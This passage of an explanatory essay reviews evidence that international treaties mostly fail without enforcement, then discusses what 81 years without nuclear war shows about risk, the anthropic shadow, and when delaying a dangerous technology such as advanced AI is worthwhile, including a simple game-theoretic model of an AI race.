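Researchers have studied agreements between countries more systematically. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured what treaties had achieved, and combined the results of the 82 better studies.

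The treaties covered six subjects: trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their authors wanted. For treaties on the other subjects, the researchers compared four design features:

- Complaints: someone can report a violation.
- Oversight: a body reviews what members do.
- Transparency: members must publish information.
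- Enforcement: members can impose penalties, such as fines or expulsion.

Only enforcement was associated with better results. This fits the earlier arms-race example, in which cheating was advantageous unless it was punished. The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, also threatened trade penalties.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they deal with trade or finance. They also report that treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

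There are several reasons to be careful with these results. One is that the method measures how clearly a study could detect an effect, which depends on the data as well as the size of the effect. The researchers had to compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, so they divided each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, to get a Z-statistic. Suppose one treaty cuts a harm by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, and another cuts it by 30 per cent, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. The first scores 4 and the second 1.5, although the second may have done far more good.

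Countries also choose which treaties to join. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, the convention may simply have attracted governments with bad records. Trade treaties may have the opposite bias, because countries tend to join when they are already opening their markets.

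The timing of the effects also makes their cause unclear. Treaties appeared to have their largest effects when governments signed them. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of treaties coming into legal force found none. Hoffman and colleagues think negotiation itself changes how governments behave. Governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change.

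The 224 studies can cover only a small part of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. Statistical studies are also badly suited to agreements that nearly every country has joined. A study of whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty reassures its members about their neighbours, for example, would have hardly any outsiders to compare them with. The findings are a good reason to doubt that a treaty will work just because governments sign it, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular security treaty has failed.

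### Why survival is weak evidence

The 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war could easily be luck, as in the example near the beginning. The calculation in that example also gives a rough upper limit on the risk over those years.

If the chance of nuclear war is *p* in every year, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)^81.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years of peace |
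|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.6% | 5% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gives what happened less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard, the record since 1945 rules out only yearly risks of nuclear war above about 3.6 per cent. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 per cent would take about 300 years without a nuclear war.

The difference between the rates in the table matters, but our survival so far is only weak evidence of which rate is right. Suppose treaties, hotlines and safer weapons had cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They would have raised the chance of surviving this long from 44 to 92 per cent. That would make them some of the most valuable policies in history. Yet someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one only a 68 per cent chance.

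The real risk varied from year to year and was presumably higher in October 1962 than in 1995, so the calculation limits only the average risk. Records of near misses add some information, though historians disagree about how close several of them came to war.

The record is also subject to a selection effect that writers on extinction call the anthropic shadow. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war every year, about 195 would have had no war after 81 years. If a war leaves nobody alive, the only historians are in those 195 worlds, and they all see a perfect record. Historians would see the same record if the annual risk were 0.1 per cent, though more worlds would have historians.

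Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Some argue that people could not have observed their own extinction, so they can learn nothing about the risk from having survived. Others argue that survival is more likely when the risk is low, so it is still some evidence that the risk was low. The problem is smaller for nuclear war, because many people would probably survive one and could write about it. It is greatest for a disaster that would kill everyone, such as the worst outcomes some researchers fear from AI, because nobody would be left to record it.

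### When delay is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. The conjecture sets no date, so it could be true even if a technology were delayed by two hundred years. People who want to control a technology may therefore not need to prevent it forever.

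The value of delay depends partly on the kind of danger. If a weapon might lead to war in any year, getting it ten years later avoids ten years of risk, even if nobody uses the time well. But if the whole danger comes when people first switch something on, waiting only postpones it unless they become better prepared.

Suppose a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each year of delay spent preparing cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. The first year lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, to 9 per cent, and the second lowers it by 0.9 points. Suppose also that going without the technology's benefits for a year is as bad as an extra 0.5 points of risk. Delay is then worthwhile for seven years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 4.8 per cent. If preparation cut the risk by only a fiftieth each year, the first year would lower it by just 0.2 points, and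 no delay would be worthwhile.

Grace gives several reasons to expect people to use the time well. Safety researchers would keep working, relations between rival countries could improve, and public opinion might change as quickly as it did about COVID-19 in February 2020. She also considers the case against delay. Researchers may learn more about safety from advanced systems than from primitive ones, so time gained now could be worth less than time gained later. If companies keep buying better chips during a pause, progress could also be faster once the pause ends.

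Rivals could use the delay to get ahead. In Grace's simple model of this problem, two players each have 10 units of wealth. Building a powerful AI costs 1 unit, and a player who builds it alone takes the other's 10. But if either player builds it, both might lose everything.

At a 50 per cent chance of disaster, if the rival holds back, a player gets 0 by holding back too and an average of −1 by building. If the rival builds, the player gets −10 by holding back and −6 by building. Each player should therefore copy the other. With these numbers, a player should build whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and hold back whatever the rival does if it is above 90 per cent.

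The lower threshold depends heavily on how bad the players think the disaster would be. If they consider it ten times worse than losing their wealth, the threshold falls from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, which is close to that threshold. So two governments could agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about whether to race, because they value winning differently.

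The timing of a delay also matters. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Few countries can do the most advanced research, and countries that ignore international rules tend not to attract the people and money it needs. Once someone has shown that a technology works, other countries know it is worth having and can copy the design. AI companies have shown that their released models work, so delay would now be most useful for more capable systems that nobody has built.
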